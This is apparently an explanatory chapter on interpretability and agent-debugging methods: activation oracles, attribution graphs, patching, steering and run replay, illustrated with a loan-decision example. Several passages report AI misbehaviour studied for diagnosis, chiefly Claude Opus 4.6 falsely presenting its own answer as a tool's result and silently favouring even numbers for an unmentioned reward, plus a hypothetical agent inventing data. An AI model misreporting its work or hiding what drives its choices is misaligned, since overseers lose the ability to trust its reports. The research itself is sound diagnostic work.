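### Working with unreliable explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for themes and give little weight to individual details. They also trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. In their tests on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at more positions were more likely to be true. Repetition within a single explanation counts for less, because the verbalizer reads its first paragraph while writing the others and may repeat a guess.

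The original text is always available, so a tool can check quotations and names automatically and mark the ones that don't appear in it. It shouldn't delete them, since a false name can still indicate the right theme. It should also separate claims about the text from claims about the model's thinking, so developers don't mistake an unchecked claim for a confirmed one.

One of Anthropic's cases closely resembles the calculator assistant. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged. The right answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so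 the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

NLAs seem less useful for questions about what a model would have done if its input had been different. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA explanations could be used to distinguish wrong multiple-choice answers that Qwen3-8B gave because of a misleading hint from wrong answers it gave for other reasons. After the first 100 training steps, neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the NLA helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Rerunning the loan application without the line about leave is still the better test for such questions.

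### Activation oracles

An NLA's explanation may never mention the thing the developer wants to know about. An activation oracle is a model that receives a question along with the activations, such as "Does the model expect the applicant's income to fall?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the target model. The prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

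h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can handle activations of very different sizes.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the question is about standing instructions, such as one to talk like a pirate, and the activations come from a conversation with a model that had those instructions. Others have a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations, and these examples can be made from any text. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 chip-hours, compared with nearly 600 for the reinforcement learning of the much smaller Gemma NLA.

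Oracles can find information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. But oracles don't learn to express doubt, so the wrong answers sounded as confident as the right ones.

Later tests were less encouraging. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, rated 49% of an oracle's answers as vague or generic. They also suspected that oracles often reconstruct the nearby words and answer from those. To test this, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from a model's work on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They gave the oracle activations from identical words in the complete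 and incomplete cases. If it had read the model's state, its answers should have differed, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases.

The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues found that, on political topics that Chinese models avoid, a Qwen oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Any oracle tool should therefore also run each question without the activations and show both answers.

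### Why leading questions invite invention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers into oracles and found that simply rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One version of a question asked why the assistant had given its answer, and another asked whether ethical concern was the reason. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

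An oracle can draw a plausible answer from the question itself, even when the activation contains nothing on the subject. "Is the model penalising parental leave?" is therefore a poor first question for the bank. It would be better to ask what the model is concerned about, then ask the same question about the application without the line on leave. If the oracle mentions a career break both times, that answer probably didn't come from the line on leave.

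Some biases in an oracle's answers are easy to correct. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the two options and averaging the results. This cancels any preference for the option that comes last. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, noticed that Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question. In a test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a flattering case above an ordinary one 83% of the time.

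Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they took ten answers and kept only items on which at least eight agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Requiring agreement filters out guesses that vary from one answer to the next, but it doesn't remove consistent biases. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic tests, for example, an oracle gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369.

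The training questions also matter. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split chains of thought in two and write questions about the later part that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Switching to these questions improved the oracle more than any other single change they made, and its answers became more specific. The added detail also gave it more chances to be wrong, and it scored worse at avoiding invented details until they added their other changes.

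Open descriptions work better when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and NLA explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. A developer is unlikely to have thought of asking about that. If one had asked, an oracle could have answered yes just because the question made it sound likely, so a theme that comes up unprompted is better evidence. Directed questions are more practical for checking one known concern across thousands of loan applications, because the answers are short and easy to count.

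### Asking the model itself

The easiest way to get a sentence about a model's state is to ask the model, which requires no access to activations. But models don't report everything they represent. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of essay writers, the age group of bloggers and the period of old books. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the texts.

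When a model describes its own thoughts, a developer can't easily tell whether it has observed them or is imitating the many people in its training data who describe theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by putting a known concept into the model and checking whether the model detected it.

1. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector for the concept.
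2. The prompt told Claude that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream, and on others nothing.
4. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise Claude could have inferred the injection from its own words.

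Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the successes. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, but they are several generations older than Claude Fable 5.2, and current models may do better or worse.

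The failures show that a model's denial can be wrong. After "ocean" was injected, Claude replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". When Claude was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment, 2 of 50 answers showed signs of awareness. Even in successful trials, Claude added unverifiable details about how the thought felt.

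Another experiment shows that a model's account of its intentions can draw on its earlier activations and still be wrong. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense, and when asked, Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional.

A model's self-report is a different kind of evidence from an NLA explanation. The model answers afterwards, with access to the whole conversation, so it may work out a sensible reason that played no part in the original decision. It may also answer dishonestly. The NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation from the moment in question and is trained to describe it as fully as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it might therefore give an honest account even when the model would not.

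Suppose the developer asked the bank's model why it declined the loan. If the answer mentioned the parental leave, though the developer hadn't hinted at it, the developer would have a good reason to test whether the leave was a cause. If the answer mentioned only the 40% limit, the leave could still have affected the decision.

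## Tracing a decision to its causes

If a probe detects the parental leave just before the bank's model declines the loan, that doesn't show that the leave contributed to the refusal. Developers can estimate or test its effect in several ways, some of which take much more computation than others.

| Method | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt comparison | Edits the input and runs the model again | A set of rollouts |
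| First-order attribution | Estimates the effect of every feature from derivatives | One backward pass, and an SAE |
| Attribution graph | Estimates which features influenced which others | Many backward passes, and a replacement model trained in advance |
| Patching and ablation | Replaces an activation and continues the run | One run for each place tested |
| Steering | Adds a vector and samples new answers | A set of rollouts for each vector and strength |

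The order from least to most compute is only rough. A single patch takes less compute than a graph if the developer already knows where to look, but searching the whole model takes far more.

### Changing the prompt

Prompt comparisons need no access to the model's internals and can quickly rule out an obvious explanation. In one case where an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the user had mentioned drinking vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary to cause the switch.

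Deleting the line about parental leave also shortens the application and moves the text after it. A better comparison replaces the line with a neutral one of the same length, such as a change of address. Even then, the developer learns only that the line affects the decision. The model might predict that the applicant's income will fall, or it might have learned to mark down any gap in employment. These faults probably need different fixes.

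### Estimating causes from gradients

A developer could test every feature of an SAE by removing it and running the model again, but OpenAI typically uses SAEs with 2 million features. First-order attribution estimates the effects of all of them from a single backward pass:

attribution = gradient × (activation − average activation)

With the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the product estimates how far that log-probability would fall if the feature returned to its average. In these invented figures, the bank's model answers with one word, without reasoning first, and gives "decline" a probability of 83%:

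| Feature | Activation | Average | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Formal letter | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Fraud | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Setting the leave feature to its average would reduce the probability to about 64% (83% × e^−0.26). Setting all three features to their averages would subtract 0.33 from the log-probability, reducing the probability to about 60%. The formal-letter feature is furthest from its average but hardly affects the answer. The fraud feature could have a strong effect, but it is no more active than usual here, so it didn't contribute.

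The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the two activation values. For example, when the bank's model reasoned first, the probability of "decline" reached 98%. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, which is only 0.02 in this case. A feature that adds 5 to the score of "decline" would therefore get an attribution of 0.1. But if "approve" is the only alternative, removing that feature would cut the probability of "decline" to about 25%, which lowers its log-probability by 1.4. The developer can avoid this problem by tracing the difference between the scores of "decline" and "approve", or reduce it by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activation values.

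In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used first-order attribution to find features behind unwanted behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the same model, one with the behaviour and one without. Subtracting one answer's attributions from the other's removed much of what the two had in common. They then steered with each of the 100 highest-ranked features and had GPT-5 grade the results.

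OpenAI's earlier method picked the features whose activations differed most between a model with the behaviour and one without it. This requires a second, closely related model, and a feature's activation can differ a great deal without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared this method with attribution on two models, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information and one that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour when used for steering, and their average effect was larger.

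The same feature ranked first for both models. It responded most to heated political argument and promoted words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Steering well-behaved models with it produced a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable endorsement, more than any other feature tested. A team that treated the two faults as unrelated might have missed this connection. However, ranking features at one layer doesn't show what activated the provocative feature or how it led to the answer.

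### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows these intermediate steps for one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a replacement model that uses features in place of the feed-forward networks. The features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a network's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation. In the paper's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.

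The replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts, after the researchers excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt by adding back the reconstruction errors and copying the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

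The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. Each edge has a strength:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4, and the "Texas" feature accounts for half of it.

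*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

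Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges, scales the inputs of each node to add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. The total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

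The software keeps the nodes that carry a chosen share of the influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got these graphs:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that the graph still contains. Some of the computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. In one representative graph, completeness was 0.80, and 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes, which nobody can trace further. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

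Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph led from the "B" in the question to the answer "B", without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The graph also omits features that something has switched off. This matters when a model invents an answer, because the cause may be a "can't answer" feature that stayed inactive.

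Developers should therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced a later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. But the replacement model's response to a change diverged from the original model's over successive layers, which makes long paths less trustworthy than short ones.

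Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe how it works:

1. The developer loads a model with its transcoders and enters a prompt.
2. The software computes the graph for the most likely next tokens, or for a chosen difference between scores, such as "decline" minus "approve".
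3. It prunes the graph and opens it in a browser, where the developer labels features and groups similar ones.
4. The developer sets selected features to new values and compares the model's output with the graph's prediction.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. "Austin" initially had a probability of 44%. After they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values, "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

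The software handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs at least 15 GB of chip memory for Gemma 2 2B. It also needs a set of transcoders, which are harder to obtain. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders takes about 210 chip-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and over 3,800 for a model with 9 billion. For a larger model such as the bank's, the team would have to train its own transcoders or trace individual neurons instead.

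### Why Claude reported 491 when its tool returned 492

In the rigged arithmetic test, the standing instructions told Claude Opus 4.6 that the user couldn't see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. Claude gave the correct answer, 491, but falsely presented it as the tool's result.

The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had used an answer from before the tool call, but Claude could have had the right answer and still meant to mislead the user about the tool. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an early look at the SAE features found some related to bugs and deception, which made researchers suspect intent.

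The attribution graph showed two routes competing to determine the answer. One started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output, and the other from an "ends in 91" feature that was active while Claude read the question, before it called the tool. Claude drew on both but attended more strongly to its own earlier result, which fits the NLA's account.

The deception features became active only after Claude had written the answer. Activations at one position can't affect earlier positions, so this later activity can't have caused the answer. An activation oracle, given the activations at the token after "491", produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had Claude continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that Claude recognised its report as misleading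 only after it had written the answer.

This account is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether Claude meant to mislead. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why Claude favoured its own result over the tool's, and an aim to mislead could have acted at that step. The lack of deception features before the answer is only weak evidence against such an aim, because SAEs and NLAs both miss things. The user's doubtful replies would also be more informative if compared with replies from runs in which the tool had returned 491.

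A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether Claude then reports 492. Researchers could also change the attention to the tool's output to see how much that attention affects the answer. Claude registered the discrepancy and didn't correct its report, so the behaviour needs fixing even if researchers find no intent.

The same competition could explain the calculator assistant's error. If the model made its own estimate while reading the question, a wrong estimate could outweigh the calculator's correct result.

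### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For the bank, the developer runs the model on the original application and on a version that replaces the mention of parental leave with a neutral line. The two texts should have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart.

Suppose the score of "decline" exceeds that of "approve" by 2.0 with the leave and by 0.5 without it. The developer takes the activation at layer 40 on the last token of the neutral line and puts it into the original run, which reduces the gap to 0.8. The patch has removed

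(2.0 − 0.8) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 80%

of the effect, so most of the leave's influence passes through that point. Testing every layer and position of a 1,000-token application would take 80,000 runs in an 80-layer model. Patching blocks of layers first, or starting with the places that attribution ranks highest, makes the search manageable.

Patching in both directions is also worthwhile because each direction can miss components that the other reveals, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. If the model needs two components together, corrupting either one in a working run breaks the output, but restoring only one in a broken run doesn't repair it. If either component is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting only one has no visible effect.

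Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero, its average or its value on an unrelated prompt. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these replacements differ in strength in ways that researchers don't control. They place the replacements on one scale, where +1 is a component's original value on a true statement, −1 is its value on a matching false statement, and 0 is halfway between. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero corresponds to −2, a larger change than switching to the false statement would cause.

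These controlled changes showed that one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the true-or-false verdict in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At least for a simple task, then, much of the cause of a decision can lie in very few neurons.

### When other components hide a cause

Removing a component can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

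*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model, which has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name, but ablating them changes the score gap between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

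Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. They then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components push against the main signal all the time, rather than lying dormant as backups. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition disappears too, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 components they tested on the true-or-false task, 52 steadily opposed the signal, roughly in proportion to its strength. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same pattern.

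If they are right, developers can find many of these backup components by making small changes to an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that this can't work for a completely dormant backup, because it looks the same as an irrelevant component until the main component is removed. The bank should allow for both possibilities, so if removing the probe's direction for parental leave at one layer doesn't reduce refusals, the developer should remove it at several layers together before ruling it out as a cause.

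### Steering with an edited explanation

Steering tests whether strengthening or weakening a concept changes what the model does. Developers usually take the vector from a probe, an SAE feature or the difference between two groups of activations. An NLA lets them write the change in words instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an explanation, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and use the difference Δ:

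h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. For the carrot rhyme, the edit replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and adjusted related words. Steering worked about half the time. But the edited text contained "mouse", so the vector may have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Without the formula, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward.

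The researchers took NLA explanations at the token that closed the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the vectors from five edited explanations, added the result at that token only, and sampled an answer. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

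The edit changed only how the explanation described the reward, so the result is hard to explain as a simple push towards odd numbers. This is fairly good evidence that Claude's representation of the reward influenced its choice. But the set-up is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt greatly altered how often Claude chose even numbers, and the experiment appears not to work on Anthropic's public API. The experiment shows that an unmentioned reward can affect an answer in this toy case, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

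A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret, because steering may work at only one token. When Lindsey and colleagues tried to change the rhyme Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, steering had an effect at the line break and at no other token they tried.

### Activations outside the normal range

Large interventions can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports this problem across a wide range of methods, including patching, and notes that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. The model may then change its answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. If steering the bank's model with "parental leave" at ten times the usual strength makes it decline everybody, developers learn little about how it decided the original applicant's case.

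A tool can warn developers about such cases. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting reward models, records the mean μ and covariance Σ of normal activations and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library flags distances above 2 by default. Developers should check this threshold against normal activations from their own model, because the distance grows with the number of dimensions. For 8,192 numbers that follow a bell curve, an ordinary activation has a D of about 90. The library also treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect exceeds a tenth of the original difference. A real cause can have an effect that large too, so the developer still has to investigate.

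A control position gives better evidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applied the same interventions at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3. The interventions pushed activations about equally far from their usual values at both tokens, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would probably have affected both positions.

A patch that stays in the normal range can still mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which a patch succeeded by activating a parallel pathway that was dormant in the original run, though other researchers dispute how common this is.

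### When several graphs fit one output

Two different graphs can reproduce the output of even a very simple model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A graph with only A predicts every output correctly, and so does a graph with only B. Preferring the smallest graph doesn't help choose between them, because both are the same size.

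A developer can tell the graphs apart by changing one component at a time. If X is 0 and the developer sets A to 1, the real model outputs 1, but the graph with only B still predicts 0, so that graph is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the graph with only A in the same way. Only the graph with both components passes both tests.

For language models, the result also depends on the researcher's choices. For one model and one task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied settings such as the ablation method, the measure of success and the prompt wording. Different reasonable settings produced different circuits, although these were more alike than random circuits of the same size. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the importance of components in GPT-2 small varied from input to input, even with exact measurements of causal effects. Better gradient estimates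 alone therefore wouldn't remove this variation.

The bank should therefore not base a fix on one graph of one refusal. It could trace twenty similar applications, repeat the analysis with different settings, and keep the features that recur. It could then suppress those features, first one at a time and then together, in applications it hasn't yet examined to test whether they affect the refusals.

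## Replaying and branching an agent's run

An attribution graph covers a single token, and an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one run. The mistake that decides the outcome can come long before anything looks wrong. Suppose the bank turns its loan model into an agent that collects the documents itself. At step 12 of a 40-step run, a lookup of the applicant's existing loans times out, and the agent fills in a plausible amount instead of trying again. At step 40, it declines the application. A graph of the word "decline" may lead back to the amount, but it won't show why the agent invented it.

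To find that out, the developer has to go back to step 12 and ideally restart the run from there to see whether the agent does the same thing again.

### What a run recorder stores

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the record of a run a trajectory. Each step contains the model's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action the agent program carried out, and what the environment returned. The proposed and executed actions need separate entries because a bug in the agent program can alter a tool call before it reaches the tool. Tool results also need two entries, one from before the agent program passes them to the model and one from after, so that the log shows where the calculator assistant lost the right number.

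The recorder stores all this along with the checkpoint, sampling settings and other items needed for an exact rerun. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, now defines shared names for model queries and tool calls, so the same viewer can read runs from different agents.

Even a complete record can take hours to read. An agent can continue for dozens of steps after a bad decision and produce a wrong result without an error message, whereas an ordinary program often stops with one near the fault.

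### Stepping through a run

Debuggers let programmers pause a program, run it one line at a time and change its variables. A conventional debugger works on an agent program, but it pauses at low-level details such as the code that contacts the model's server. Hutter and Pradel built AgentStepper, released in February 2026, to pause at the agent's actions instead.

| Ordinary debugger | AgentStepper |
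|---|---|
| Breakpoint at a line of code | Pause before or after a model query or tool call |
| Step to the next line | Run one event, then wait |
| Change a variable | Edit a prompt, a response, a tool call or a tool's output |
| Commit history kept by the programmer | Automatic commit after every tool call, showing which lines of code changed |

AgentStepper shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent program and the model, the other between the program and its tools. A language model sums up each message in one sentence, which the developer can click to read the full text. The developer can also compare two messages, such as successive prompts, to see what changed.

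In the calculator case, the developer could pause the run after the calculator returns its result, replace the result with an unusual number such as 7,777, and see whether the agent program or the model loses the new number.

Hutter and Pradel connected AgentStepper to three existing coding agents, SWE-Agent, RepairAgent and ExecutionAgent. Each needed only five to seven calls to the debugger and 39 to 42 changed lines of code, because agents usually send all their queries and tool calls through a few central functions. SWE-Agent edits a copy of the code in an isolated container and normally copies the changes out only after a successful run, so Hutter and Pradel also had to make it copy them out after every tool call. They also spent time learning how each agent works, which an agent's own developers wouldn't need to do.

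One-sentence summaries make a long run easier to scan, but they can omit the detail that matters. For example, "The tool returned the applicant's existing loans" reads the same whether the amount returned was right or wrong. AgentStepper also instructs the summarising model to focus on what is new since the previous message, so a faulty instruction that appears in every prompt could be missing from nearly all the summaries. The summaries are useful for finding the right part of a run, but developers still need to read the full messages there.

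### What a study of twelve people can show

Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with six computer science students and six doctoral candidates. Half used AgentStepper, and the other half read the raw logs in a code editor. Everyone answered 14 questions about one run and then looked for a bug in each of two agent programs, with 12 minutes per bug.

| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 attempts (17%) | 6 of 10 attempts (60%) |
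| Median comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper group has only ten attempts because the researchers excluded a participant who already knew the two agents.

One bug suggests why the difference in bugs found is so large. RepairAgent's program failed to apply one of the agent's code changes, although the tool reported success. Someone reading the log would see the success message, but AgentStepper's change history showed that the code hadn't changed.

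The size of the benefit is much less certain. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for the bugs, but by Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if AgentStepper made no difference. Even that figure treats two attempts by the same person as independent. The three-point difference on the comprehension test is no evidence of an improvement. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how much frustration they reported.

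All the participants worked with finished runs, so the study mainly tested the display. It says little about whether breakpoints and live editing help.

### Editing a team of agents

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a Microsoft tool built around editing the messages that agents in a team send each other. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. When a developer edits an old message, the tool restores the agents' states from just before that message and starts a new branch, which appears in its own column next to the original.

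In a test with six people, AGDebugger's editing features didn't improve participants' descriptions of what had gone wrong. Participants spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they changed anything. Eight other people then had half an hour to steer a failing team of agents to the right answer on a research question. Only two succeeded, but the group gave the reset feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. Participants said their edits had helped them understand how the agents worked, which may explain the high rating.

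More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific. For example, one participant told the web-browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row. Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the conversation. Later edits may have had less influence because the model still had all the earlier messages in its context.

Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, since the model might have responded differently without it. To separate the effect of an edit from chance, a tool has to run the continuation many times both with and without the edit.

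### Searching thousands of runs

A debugger is little help in finding out what usually goes wrong across 10,000 runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a free tool that applies "scanners" to large collections of transcripts. Each scanner looks for one kind of event, such as a refusal or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The institute recommends reading some transcripts before designing a scanner, then checking a sample of its results against human judgement. This check matters most for long runs, because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question.

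*Docent Agent*, from the research organisation Transluce, searches the run data, uses a language model to read individual transcripts, and cites the runs behind each claim in its report. Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and Transluce attributed the lower score to these time-outs. A developer who had read only a few failed runs might have blamed the model's coding.

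Comparing failed runs with successful ones is essential. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites a catalogue of agent failures in which missing or faulty checks were also common in successful runs. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably have concluded that these problems caused the failures.

Even a clear difference between failed and successful runs is only a correlation. The same paper used two language models to classify 41 studies of agent failure. One counted a single study that restored a working intermediate state and let the same agent continue, and the other counted three.

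### Branching from one step

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) tests a decision by keeping everything before it fixed, changing only the context that the model sees at that point, and comparing samples from the two versions. Rerunning the loan agent from the beginning is a poor way to test what happened at step 12, because the new run might never reach the same situation or might end differently for an unrelated reason.

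*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for testing a different action:

1. The tool repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly.
2. It replaces the agent's next action with another one.
3. The same agent continues alone, with the same settings, until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. The tool repeats the procedure with the agent's original action in place of the new one.

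effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The last step is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. If the loan agent handles an application correctly in 60% of continuations after a changed action and in 55% after its original action, most of the successes after the change came from sampling again. The 60% figure alone would make the change look like a better repair than it is.

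A replacement action tests a repair the developer already has in mind. Without requiring a proposed repair, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose again at one step and measures how much the results change, which shows how much they depended on the original choice. This test won't highlight a mistake the agent would nearly always repeat, so the developer needs both methods.

### Restoring the environment

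*ReplayRCA* can require an exact match because its environment is a simulation that always responds the same way. Real agents change files, start programs and write to databases on other computers. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if only the files are restored, they no longer match the state of the programs still running. A test server might, for instance, keep using settings from a file that no longer exists. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote systems, so one command can undo both a new file and a database entry, or start a separate branch in which the agent tries something else.

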